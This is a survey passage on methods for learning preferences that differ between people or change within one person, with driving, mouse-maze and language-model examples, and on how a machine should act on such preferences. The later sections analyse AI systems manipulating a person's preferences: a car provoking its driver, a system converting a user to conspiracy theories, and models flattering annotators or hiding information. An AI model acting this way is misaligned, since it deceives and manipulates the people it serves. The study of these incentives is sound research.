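The researchers would first check how often repeated answers differ. The driver in the cut-in example usually holds her place after being cut off and usually yields after being let through. Two of her answers to the same comparison therefore differ 26% of the time when both follow the same kind of clip, and 74% of the time when one follows a cut-in and the other follows being let through. For someone whose preferences don't depend on the clips, the two figures would be equal. If moods outlast the clips, answers from the same session should also agree more often than answers from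 different days.

A large effect of the clips would still not prove that she has hidden modes, because one reward function that includes context can produce it too. The researchers would therefore fit three models to each person's answers:

- one reward function that ignores the opening clip
- one reward function in which the clip changes the weights
- several modes, with gate weights that depend on the clip

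Each model should include a rate of careless clicks so that carelessness isn't mistaken for an extra mode. Easy questions help measure that rate, such as pairs of trajectories that differ only in that one has much more clearance.

The models should then predict answers to kinds of question they were not fitted to. Holding out random answers would be a weak test, since the same questions would also appear in the fitting data. A better test would fit the models mainly to pairs that differ in one feature, then have them predict trade-offs. In the earlier calculation, the cut-in driver picked the firmer trajectory with less clearance 64% of the time, while a single reward function with context predicted 42%. About 30 answers to questions like that would, on average, favour the correct model by 20 to 1. Four such comparisons after the cut-in clip would provide 32 answers.

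The researchers could choose the number of modes by comparing models of different sizes, as Bıyık suggests, but they also need to know how often this procedure finds modes that don't exist. For each participant, they could take the best-fitting single reward function with context, simulate 288 answers from it, and rerun the whole analysis on those answers. If the analysis finds two modes in a fifth of these simulated people, then finding two modes in a fifth of the real participants isn't evidence that any of them switch. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers could also simulate people who do have two modes, to check whether 288 answers are enough to detect both modes.

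## What other methods learn preferences that differ or change?

The study proposed above would need four sessions to get 288 answers from one driver, whereas a program that only records behavior can use every decision as data. Much of the research on rewards that change within one individual relies on observed behavior, usually that of mice. Language-model researchers use comparisons, but mainly to learn how users differ.

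### Goals that drift

Early work on several reward functions kept the reward fixed within each trajectory. *Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Babes, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) grouped whole trajectories and fitted one reward function to each group.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, removed that restriction. They used recordings from an earlier experiment in which ten thirsty mice spent seven hours exploring a dark maze with 127 locations and a water port at one dead end. Ten other mice, which were not thirsty, explored the maze without the port.

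The method describes a mouse's reward with a few *goal maps*. Each map u_k gives a reward to every location s, and a weight α_k,t sets how much that map counts t seconds into a trip:

r_t(s) = α_1,t u_1(s) + … + α_K,t u_K(s)

Each weight equals its value one second earlier plus a small random change, so the model favours gradual shifts. Using maps also reduces the number of unknowns. For a 20-second trip, two maps and their weights require 294 numbers, while a separate reward for every location and second would require 2,540.

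From 160 trips by the thirsty mice, the program recovered a "water" map and a "home" map. The water port was the most rewarding place at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in the maze but not home. On held-out trips, the model predicted the mice's moves much better than two methods with a static reward function.

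The gradual change in the weights is only weak evidence that each mouse's preferences change gradually, because all the trips in a group share one set of weights. The researchers used a clustering program to pick out about 200 similar trips for each group. Suppose every mouse cares only about water until some moment between the third and ninth second, and then only about home. The shared weights would still change smoothly, because the mice switch at different times.

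*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses modes that switch abruptly. A reward that can change is harder to identify than a fixed one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many static reward functions can already explain the same behaviour, and that with a changing reward this ambiguity can arise at every time step. The paper reduces the ambiguity by assuming either that the reward switches as rarely as possible or that the rewards at different times share a few features.

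### Modes that depend on place and history

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, which is closer to the reward dynamics of Basu and colleagues. SWIRL models an animal as having several modes, each with its own reward function, and the chance of entering a mode depends on the animal's current mode and location. It learns these probabilities, whereas Basu and colleagues fixed the table G in advance and, in practice, made it uniform.

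The reward can also depend on where the animal has just been. In the maze, the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk gained nothing by staying.

Like EM-DPO, SWIRL learns by alternating between two steps, but it estimates which mode was active at each moment rather than each user's type.

Ke and colleagues first tested this on simulated trajectories in a grid of 25 squares, where they knew the true rewards. They compared four versions of the model, varying whether switching depended on location and whether reward depended on the previous location. Only the version with both dependences recovered both reward functions accurately.

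They then applied SWIRL to the thirsty mice, using 238 trajectories of 500 steps each without first selecting similar trips. Three modes fitted best, and the researchers named them water, home and explore. Visits to the port usually came near the end of a water segment, although SWIRL's input did not include the port's location. In explore mode, the reward was 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

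The model with several modes described the mice better than the static model, but the static model also had no memory of where the mouse had been. A mouse with one reward function might also go to the port, drink and leave if water is worth less to it just after a drink. This is the missing-feature problem from the previous section, with the time since the last drink as the missing feature. A fairer test would give that feature to a model with a single reward function.

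A second dataset gives some evidence besides the recorded behaviour. Researchers recorded the movements and dopamine levels of mice as they wandered around an empty arena. Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in reward. Ke and colleagues described each of 159 trajectories as a sequence of nine behaviours, such as grooming and sniffing, and fitted five modes. The learned rewards had correlations with dopamine levels of 0.40 and 0.48 for two of the modes, and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three. No study discussed so far has a comparable physical measurement for drivers.

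The model with one reward function was a poor baseline in this dataset. Its average log-likelihood per action was −2.206, which is slightly worse than the −2.197 expected from guessing at random among nine behaviours, if the scores use natural logarithms. Outperforming it is therefore weak evidence that the mice had several reward functions. The modes that became more common late in the recordings also favoured pausing, so tiredness may explain some of the change.

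### When frustration builds up

A driver stuck behind a slow car becomes more impatient as the minutes pass, but the model Basu and colleagues implemented uses only the last clip. SWIRL can include a longer history, but only by treating each sequence of locations as a separate state. In a 127-location maze, a history of just two locations already gives 16,129 combinations.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small recurrent neural network instead. The network reads the trajectory one step at a time, keeps a running summary and outputs a probability for each mode. The method, PRISM, multiplies each mode's probability by how likely the observed action is in that mode, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It weights each action by these rescaled probabilities when it estimates each mode's reward function.

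One of their simulations resembles the impatient driver. An agent tries to reach a goal but keeps running into barriers, and a hidden counter goes up by one each time. The probability that it gives up is 0.15 times the counter, up to a maximum of 0.9. If agents can give up only when they hit a barrier, about two thirds will have done so by the third barrier. A model in which the next mode depends only on the current one can't represent this, because it has no record of earlier barriers.

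PRISM recovered the values of the "give up" mode more accurately than a method with memoryless switching (average error 5.60 against 6.12). For the "reach the goal" mode, a method with a single reward function was the most accurate (2.06 against 2.40 for PRISM). The paper's main text claims PRISM had the lowest error in both modes, but its table contradicts this.

On held-out data from the thirsty mice, PRISM's average log-likelihood was −0.65 and SWIRL's was −0.73. If these are natural logarithms averaged over decisions, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, and SWIRL gave it 48%.

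This comparison may be unfair. At each step, PRISM's network receives the action taken as well as the location. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one mode that always turns left and another that always turns right. A network that receives the turn as input can select the matching mode and appear to predict every turn, although no method could predict more than half of them on average. If the held-out scores used the same inputs, they overstate how well PRISM predicts behaviour.

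Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four modes, it separated approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. These are stages of one task, and someone who picks up a cup and then puts it on a shelf has not changed her mind about what she wants. Finding such modes in human data therefore does not show that people's preferences switch.

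Like all learning from demonstrations, watching also has the drawback that people may not want a car to drive the way they do, as the earlier study of student passengers showed.

### Hidden differences between users

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that score highly under a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to users with different preferences. Each user has a hidden list of numbers, z, which affects how the reward model scores every response. The logit model still links these scores to the user's choices.

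One neural network, the *encoder*, reads a few of a user's answers and estimates z and the uncertainty of that estimate. A second network, the *decoder*, takes z and a response and calculates the reward. The researchers train both together to predict the user's choices, with a penalty when the encoder's estimates are far from a standard normal distribution. The only extra information the method needs is which answers came from the same person.

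In a simplified example, half of all users want detailed responses, half want brief ones, and each user picks the preferred kind 90% of the time. A single reward model can predict only 50% of these choices correctly. After one answer from a user, a program that models both types of user can predict the next with 82% accuracy. After two matching answers, its accuracy is 89%, close to the maximum of 90%.

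Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed existing methods by 10 to 25% on several language datasets. They also tested the method in three simulated robot tasks and used uncertainty about z to choose which questions to ask a new user.

This method models differences between people. Its training objective treats a user's answers as an unordered set generated by a single z. In the example, if one person wanted detail or brevity at random for each question, earlier answers would not help predict later ones, and accuracy would stay at 50%. If her mood had a 90% chance of lasting until the next question, one answer would correctly predict the next 76% of the time, but older answers would be less and less informative. A designer could treat each session as a new user, which would work if her mood lasted for the whole session.

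### When the hidden variable goes unused

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning can turn back into a single reward model without warning. The decoder sees the full text of every response, so it can often fit the data fairly well without z. If the encoder's estimates of z are noisy, ignoring them may be easier than learning to use them. The penalty on the encoder then pushes it towards giving the same estimate for everyone, which statisticians call *posterior collapse*.

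To detect it, Kim and Kim reverse all of a user's answers to create an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. If z records anything about preferences, the encoder should give these two users different estimates. On a simple dataset about pets, the version built on a 3-billion-parameter language model gave them estimates of opposite sign, but the version built on an 8-billion-parameter model gave them the same estimate. The encoder also failed to separate the types of user in harder datasets, where two or four types judged responses by standards such as helpfulness and honesty.

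This finding qualifies the 10 to 25% gain, because a collapsed model has no advantage over a single reward function for users who disagree. It also gives designers an easy check to run before they trust a personalised model.

Kim and Kim turn the same idea into a training rule. If μ is the encoder's average estimate for a user and μ′ is its estimate for the imaginary opposite, the rule adds a penalty of

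½ [1 + cos(μ, μ′)]

This is 0 when the two estimates point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way. Another penalty keeps the encoder's uncertainty the same for both users. The method also lets the estimated distribution of z be more complicated than a normal distribution, and adjusts how much z affects each user's rewards. Kim and Kim report less collapse and better predictions than with the original method.

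The mirror rule alone doesn't guarantee that the model learns how real users differ. The penalty would be zero even if an encoder gave all real users one estimate and all imaginary users its opposite. Designers need to check that the estimates separate real users who disagree. Like the original method, this method assigns one hidden variable to each person and does not model changes of mood.

### Sharing reward functions across users or over time

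The goal-map formula also suggests a simpler way to personalise a language model. Replace the second t with a user h, and the maps with K *base rewards* that every user shares:

R_h(A) = α_h,1 u_1(A) + … + α_h,K u_K(A)

Such a model is called *low-rank* because it builds every user's reward from a few base rewards. Once the program has learned the base rewards, it needs only K weights for each new user. The user's reward is then the same weighted sum used in robotics, with base rewards in place of features, so the methods described earlier for choosing questions apply directly. A mixture such as EM-DPO is the special case in which each user puts all the weight on one base reward. Neither model can represent a preference that isn't a weighted sum of its base rewards.

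Letting each weight depend on both the user and the time would allow preferences to differ between users and change over time. Under Ashwood and colleagues' random-walk assumption, the program would gradually rely less on older answers. Suppose a person compares options that differ by one unit of a single feature, and her weight on that feature changes by about 0.1 between questions. If most of the choices are close, the program would effectively rely on her last 20 or so answers.

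That works for a taste that changes over weeks, but not for a driver whose mood changes every few questions. For the 70/30 driver from earlier, the last 20 answers would usually contain both moods, so the estimate would stay near the same misleading compromise that a static reward function gives. Modes are useful when preferences change too quickly for a program to collect enough answers to track them.

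### Asking during the task

Another way to deal with changing preferences is to ask the person while the robot is working, when the answer matters. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) developed a method for this in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*. Before the robot starts, a program trains it on many possible reward functions. In their driving simulator, these differed in preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. While driving, the car estimates the probability of each reward function and sometimes asks the person to choose between two actions, such as slowing down and changing lanes.

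The car asks only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold. Let Q(a) be the total reward that the person can expect if the car takes action a now. The value of a question with two possible answers is

P(answer 1) max E[Q(a) | answer 1] + P(answer 2) max E[Q(a) | answer 2] − max E[Q(a)]

where each maximum is over the car's actions and each average E is over the possible reward functions.

Suppose the car is behind a slower one and can overtake only on the right. Overtaking is worth 2 to an assertive driver and −2 to a cautious one, slowing down is worth 0 to both, and the program treats the two types as equally likely. Without further information, both actions have an expected value of 0. If asked to choose, an assertive driver would pick overtaking 88% of the time and a cautious one 12% of the time. If the person picks overtaking, the expected value of overtaking rises to 1.52. If she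 picks slowing down, the car slows down, which is worth 0. Each answer is equally likely, so the question is worth half of 1.52, or 0.76. The question would be worth nothing if the road ahead were clear and both types wanted the same thing, no matter how uncertain the driver's type was.

The formula printed in the paper finds the best action for each reward function before averaging, so under exact Bayesian updating every question has a value of zero. In the example, the average is 1 both before and after the question. The version above matches the paper's description in words, which is the expected improvement in the robot's action.

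In an online study, 22 people stated their preferred speed and lane, then supervised a simulated car on a crowded highway. Each person completed five drives with each of three methods for choosing when the car would ask a question. One method used the value of the question, one had the car ask when it was uncertain about the value of its best action, and one had it ask at random times. The first five rows of the table are ratings out of 7.

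| Measure | Value of the question | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at important moments | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Offered reasonable options | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| Asked intelligent questions | 4.86 | 4.27 | 3.55 |
| Adapted to the person | 5.32 | 5.05 | 4.23 |
| Drove as the person wanted | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
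| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The new method scored significantly higher than random questions on all five statements, but significantly higher than the uncertainty method on only one, asking at important moments. The study supports choosing questions by their value. Because all three cars asked during the drive, it doesn't show that asking then is better than asking beforehand.

The study also doesn't show that the method can follow a change of mood. The researchers told participants to express consistent preferences, and the program treats every answer in a drive as coming from one reward function. In the overtaking example, each answer shifts the odds between the two types by a factor of about 7.4. If a driver gives eight cautious answers and then becomes impatient, it takes eight assertive answers just to bring the odds back to even.

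A small fix is to have the program assume a 10% chance that the driver's type changes between questions. One assertive answer would then lower the probability that she is cautious from 98% to 51%, and a second would lower it to 12%. The car would have to ask more often, though, because old answers might no longer apply.

Asking during the task also requires the person to reply quickly. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in city traffic and suggest predicting upcoming decisions so that the car can ask earlier. Asking earlier would work less well when the person's mood changes suddenly, such as after another car cuts in, because she would have to answer before the event that changes her preference.

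### How the methods compare

The table includes the hierarchical queries and rankings described in earlier sections. "Modes" here includes any change in an individual's reward function.

| Method | What it observes | Can modes change within one individual? | What designers must supply | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical queries | Linked comparisons | Yes, depending on the last trajectory | Features, number of modes, table G | 10 people; no clear switching |
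| Rankings | Rankings of six trajectories | Yes, at random between questions | Features, number of modes | 24 and 26 people; researchers created the modes |
| Goal maps, Ashwood and colleagues | Movements | Yes, gradually | Similar trips, number of maps, effects of each action | Mice |
| SWIRL, Ke and colleagues | Movements or sequences of behaviours | Yes, depending on mode and location | Number of modes, length of history, effects of each action | Mice |
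| PRISM, Sheng and colleagues | Movements | Yes, depending on the whole history | Number of modes, a finite list of states, effects of each action | Mice; recordings of people operating a robot |
| Variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues | Several comparisons from each user | No | Which user gave each answer | Simulated robot tasks and language datasets |
| Swap-guided learning, Kim and Kim | Several comparisons from each user | No | Which user gave each answer | Language datasets with known user types |
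| Online questions, Myers and colleagues | Choices between actions during the task | No, not within a drive | A range of possible reward functions, a threshold for asking | 22 people, told to be consistent |

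## Which preference should a machine act on when a person has several?

Even if one of these methods works, and a car learns a driver's two reward functions and how often each applies, it still has to choose how to drive. It could maximise her reward in the mode she is in now, maximise her average reward across modes, maximise her reward in the mode where it is lowest, follow the preference she endorses on reflection, or ask her.

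These options lead the car to choose different speeds for the driver whose weight on speed is +4 in 70% of her choices and −4 in the rest. The car can drive at a speed of 1, 0.5 or 0, with everything else equal. Her regret is the reward she loses compared with the best speed for her mode at the time.

| Speed | Regret when she likes speed | Regret when she dislikes speed | Expected regret | Largest regret |
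|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 4 |

Maximising average reward is the same as minimising expected regret, and here both give speed 1. The single weight fitted to her answers also leads to speed 1 here. Minimising the largest regret gives speed 0.5, which is not her favourite in either mode.

Acting on her current mode causes no regret if the car always identifies that mode correctly. If the car misidentifies it with probability e, whichever mode she is in, her expected regret is 4e. This is lower than the 1.2 from averaging as long as e is below 0.3. In the cut-in example, a car that chose the more likely mode after each clip would be wrong 12% of the time.

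The car can tolerate fewer misreadings when mistakes in one mode cause more regret. With weights of +1 in 70% of choices and −10 in the rest, averaging picks speed 0, for an expected regret of 0.7. If the car instead acts on its reading of her mode and is wrong with probability e, its expected regret is 0.7 × 1 × e + 0.3 × 10 × e = 3.7e, so averaging is better once e exceeds 19%.

Asking is one way to lower e. If the car offers the driver with weights of ±4 a choice between speeds 1 and 0, she picks the one she prefers 98.2% of the time. Acting on her answer leaves an expected regret of 0.07, which is about 1.13 lower than with averaging, not counting the burden of interrupting her. If there is a 10% chance that her mood flips before the car acts, the expected regret rises to 0.46.

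### The case for the average

Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging. Adding a constant to all of one type of user's rewards doesn't change any answer, so they want a rule that ranks the options the same way whatever these constants are. They prove that if each option's score depends only on that option's rewards, and the rule meets some mild conditions, the score must be a weighted sum of those rewards plus a constant. They consider the average across users the natural choice, because other weights would count people unequally.

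This result is about finding one policy for everybody. Designers need such a policy if the machine can't identify the type of user it is serving, or if they put a shared standard of truth or safety above individual preferences. A car that can infer its driver's mode reasonably well doesn't need a single policy.

As described earlier, anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward in general, but pairs on which every type of user agrees can. If the first option's reward exceeds the second's by d₁ for one type and d₂ for another, then

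P(both pick the first) / P(both pick the second) = exp(d₁ + d₂)

The unanimous answers therefore follow a logit model of the summed rewards, which rank the options in the same way as the average.

Keeping only the unanimous answers can discard a lot of data. If two types have weights of +4 and −4, their answers about speeds one unit apart would agree only 3.5% of the time. With more than three types, the researchers prove that no objective that trains the policy directly can use the disagreements and still guarantee finding the best policy. They suggest fitting a separate reward function to each type and averaging the results. Learning a driver's modes is therefore useful even when the designer wants a single compromise policy.

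Shirali and colleagues also say that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question. For example, a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Protecting the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Its method first sorts users into groups, much as EM-DPO does, and fits a reward model to each group. Then, at each step of training a language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

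The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%.

They then compared trained language models with the model they had started from, using 50 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. Across three pairs of groups, models trained on a single reward from ten-to-one data won 45 to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while MaxMin models won 56 to 60%. The MaxMin models' win rates were only 1 to 8 percentage points higher than those of single-reward models trained on data split equally between the groups, and with 50 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of skewed data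 than of MaxMin's advantage over training on balanced data.

Maximising the lowest reward is one of the rules that the theorem by Shirali and colleagues excludes. The driver example shows why, since adding a constant to all her rewards in the mode where she dislikes speed, as in the table, changes none of her answers.

| Constant | Lowest reward at speed 1 | Lowest reward at speed 0.5 | Lowest reward at speed 0 | Speed chosen |
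|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Designers who use this rule have to fix the constants another way, such as by giving a standard option the same reward in every mode.

Minimising the largest regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, avoids the problem because the constants cancel when one reward is subtracted from another. The theorem doesn't exclude this rule, since regret also depends on the other options available. The drawback is that adding an option can change the rule's choice even when the rule doesn't choose the new option. If the car could also drive at speed 2, the rule would choose speed 1 instead of 0.5.

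### When the groups are moments of one person's life

A common objection to averaging preferences across people is that a minority may suffer for the benefit of others. When the average is across one driver's modes, the same person bears the losses and enjoys the gains. She might accept a few fast drives that she dislikes in exchange for more that she enjoys. This defence of averaging fails when later drives can't make up for a loss, as with a crash on an icy road.

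It's also less clear how much each mode should count. In a population, each person can count once, but a mode's share is the fraction of her choices the driver makes in that mode, which depends on the traffic she meets. If she starts commuting through traffic jams, her impatient mode will pull the average further towards it, although what she wants in each mode hasn't changed. The size of her weights also partly reflects how consistently she chooses, so if anger makes her more decisive without making her care more, averaging gives her angry moments too much influence.

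Philosophers have studied a similar problem in decisions that may change what a person values, such as becoming a parent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Richard Pettigrew treats such a decision as one the person makes on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because their sacrifices put her where she is now. Pettigrew favours a weighted average of the selves' values, in which the weights don't have to match how long each self lasts. For the driver, speed 1 stops being the best choice once a moment when she dislikes speed counts more than 2.3 times as much as a moment when she likes it.

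She may also have a view about which of her modes should count. Suppose she says, when calm, that the car should never drive fast just because she is annoyed. Speed 0 could then be the right choice when she is annoyed, even though she would regret it at the time. Expected regret can't settle this, because it treats her preferences in every mode as equally legitimate.

A person is also in some mode when she reflects, and her later judgements aren't always better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes two groups of people whose moral choices became more predictable over several sessions and drew on fewer features. They may have stopped considering all the information, in which case a machine should arguably follow their earlier choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

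*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption that preferences are the basic standard. It argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate. A professional chauffeur doesn't speed up on ice because the passenger is impatient, and a car could follow the same norm whatever mode its driver is in. The norm would rule out some dangerous choices, but it wouldn't help the car choose between two safe speeds.

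### Steering the person

So far, we have assumed that the car can't change the driver's mode. But her gate weights describe which events change it, so a car that plans ahead could use them to influence her.

Suppose the car always identifies her mode correctly and drives in the best way for it. Her reward is 4 when she likes speed and 0 when she doesn't, for an average of 2.8. Suppose also that the car can leave gaps that invite other drivers to cut in, and that the annoyance makes her like speed in 90% of her choices instead of 70%. Her average reward would rise to 3.6, so a program that maximised it would leave the gaps in order to annoy her.

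Her answers don't determine which way such a program would steer her. If a constant of 5 is added to her rewards in the mode that dislikes speed, that mode is worth 5 and the other is worth 4, so the program would steer her toward disliking speed. The constants can be ignored when the car chooses only a speed, because they add the same amount to every option, but they matter once the car's actions change how often each mode occurs.

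Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine whose actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. In their version, the machine's actions can also change the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probability of the next state of the world s′ and the next cognitive state θ′ after action a is

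T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. A driver's mode is one example of θ.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100, but if the system does it anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates it at +100 from then on. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps gives a total of

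−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The total is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a permanent change in a person's reward function. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the best average reward after it, as the changed person judges it, is higher than the best average reward without it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the driver, because her modes come and go, but the incentive to annoy her arises in the same way.

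Having a machine plan over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. For example, clickbait raises a user's engagement now but damages trust later. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead would therefore choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead might not.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a machine that can influence a person's reward function, and find a weakness in each.

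| Objective | Which reward function judges each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's reward function at that moment | Favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The one the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The one the person had at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person unhappy |
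| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that; can still encourage influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, with no influence allowed on how it changes | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking one step ahead | Limits the machine's abilities; still allows clickbait |
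| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it; can still encourage influence |
| ParetoUD | All possible ones, each of which must rate the machine's behaviour at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only behaviour that passes |

In the speed example, serving the driver's current mode had no regret. But if the car plans ahead, this becomes the real-time objective, which scores each moment by the mode she is in at that moment, and so encourages the car to influence her mode. The car could instead follow the preferences she endorses on reflection. That would make them a privileged reward, used to judge outcomes whatever mode she is in.

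An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why even a fixed reward function can be harmful. In it, a character named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI system that maximised his initial reward would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, although he would then rate every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues argue that training methods already in use resemble some of these objectives. Training recommender systems on engagement over time resembles the real-time objective. Standard training from human feedback resembles the final one, because annotators judge a response after they have read it. A language model can therefore score well by flattering the annotator or hiding information.

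ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, considers only behaviours that pass the test for being "unambiguously desirable" (UD). From these, the machine picks one that no other can beat on some reward functions without doing worse on others.

The speed example shows how strict the test is. Suppose inaction means driving at speed 0.5. A car that drove at speed 1 when the driver liked speed and at 0 when she didn't would have an average speed of 0.7. Each reward function applies to the whole journey, including the moments spent in the other mode, so this car would score below inaction on the one with a weight of −4. It would fail the test even though it always gave her what she wanted at the time. Under the test, the car could still keep a greater distance from other cars if that increased the reward in both modes.

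The natural shifts objective might suit the driver better. The car would judge its plans by the modes she would have been in without its influence, so it would gain nothing by annoying her into a different one. The constants would also cancel, as they do for every objective in the table except real-time and final reward. But the designers would have to predict what those modes would be. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and it's not obvious what it would mean for a car that is already driving.

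The researchers assumed that the machine knew every reward function and how each of its actions would change the person, so better methods for learning modes won't remove the difficulty. They also note that changing the story about Bob without changing the numbers can make the same influence seem desirable. Designers must either be very cautious or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

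### Replies and later work

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take the second approach. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They propose maximising an estimate of the person's well-being, with limits on how the machine may change that person, rather than trying to prevent influence.

One proposed limit is on how much conflict the machine may cause over time between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another is on how much the person may regret the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end. A third is on how far the machine may shift her preferences and beliefs.

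The limit on regret has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets, so a system that converted him would satisfy the limit. A machine could also reduce inner conflict by strengthening one competing preference until it dominated. Preventing manipulation would therefore depend mostly on the limit on influence, but Kanwal and Tran don't derive a threshold for it. They present their mathematics as a sketch for others to develop.

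Some later work tries to separate acceptable influence from harmful influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts an AI system's effect on someone's moral judgements as a distortion if the result doesn't reflect the person's "authentic values". This definition doesn't settle which of the driver's modes a machine should act on, because applying it requires already knowing which mode is authentic.

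Avoiding influence can also cause problems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants which keep serving the preferences they have already inferred may tie users to outdated values and slow moral change in society. The initial-reward objective has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

Some people would rather make the decision themselves. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". Asking the driver respects that wish, but it doesn't entirely remove the car's influence. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that the wording of a question affects the answer. For example, people are more likely to choose a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

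The driver could also give instructions about the influence itself, such as telling the car never to provoke her. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express such a preference, because each reward function scores what the machine does and not the change from one reward function to another. The instruction could be a fixed constraint on the car's plans, but to enforce it, the car would need to reliably know what provokes her.
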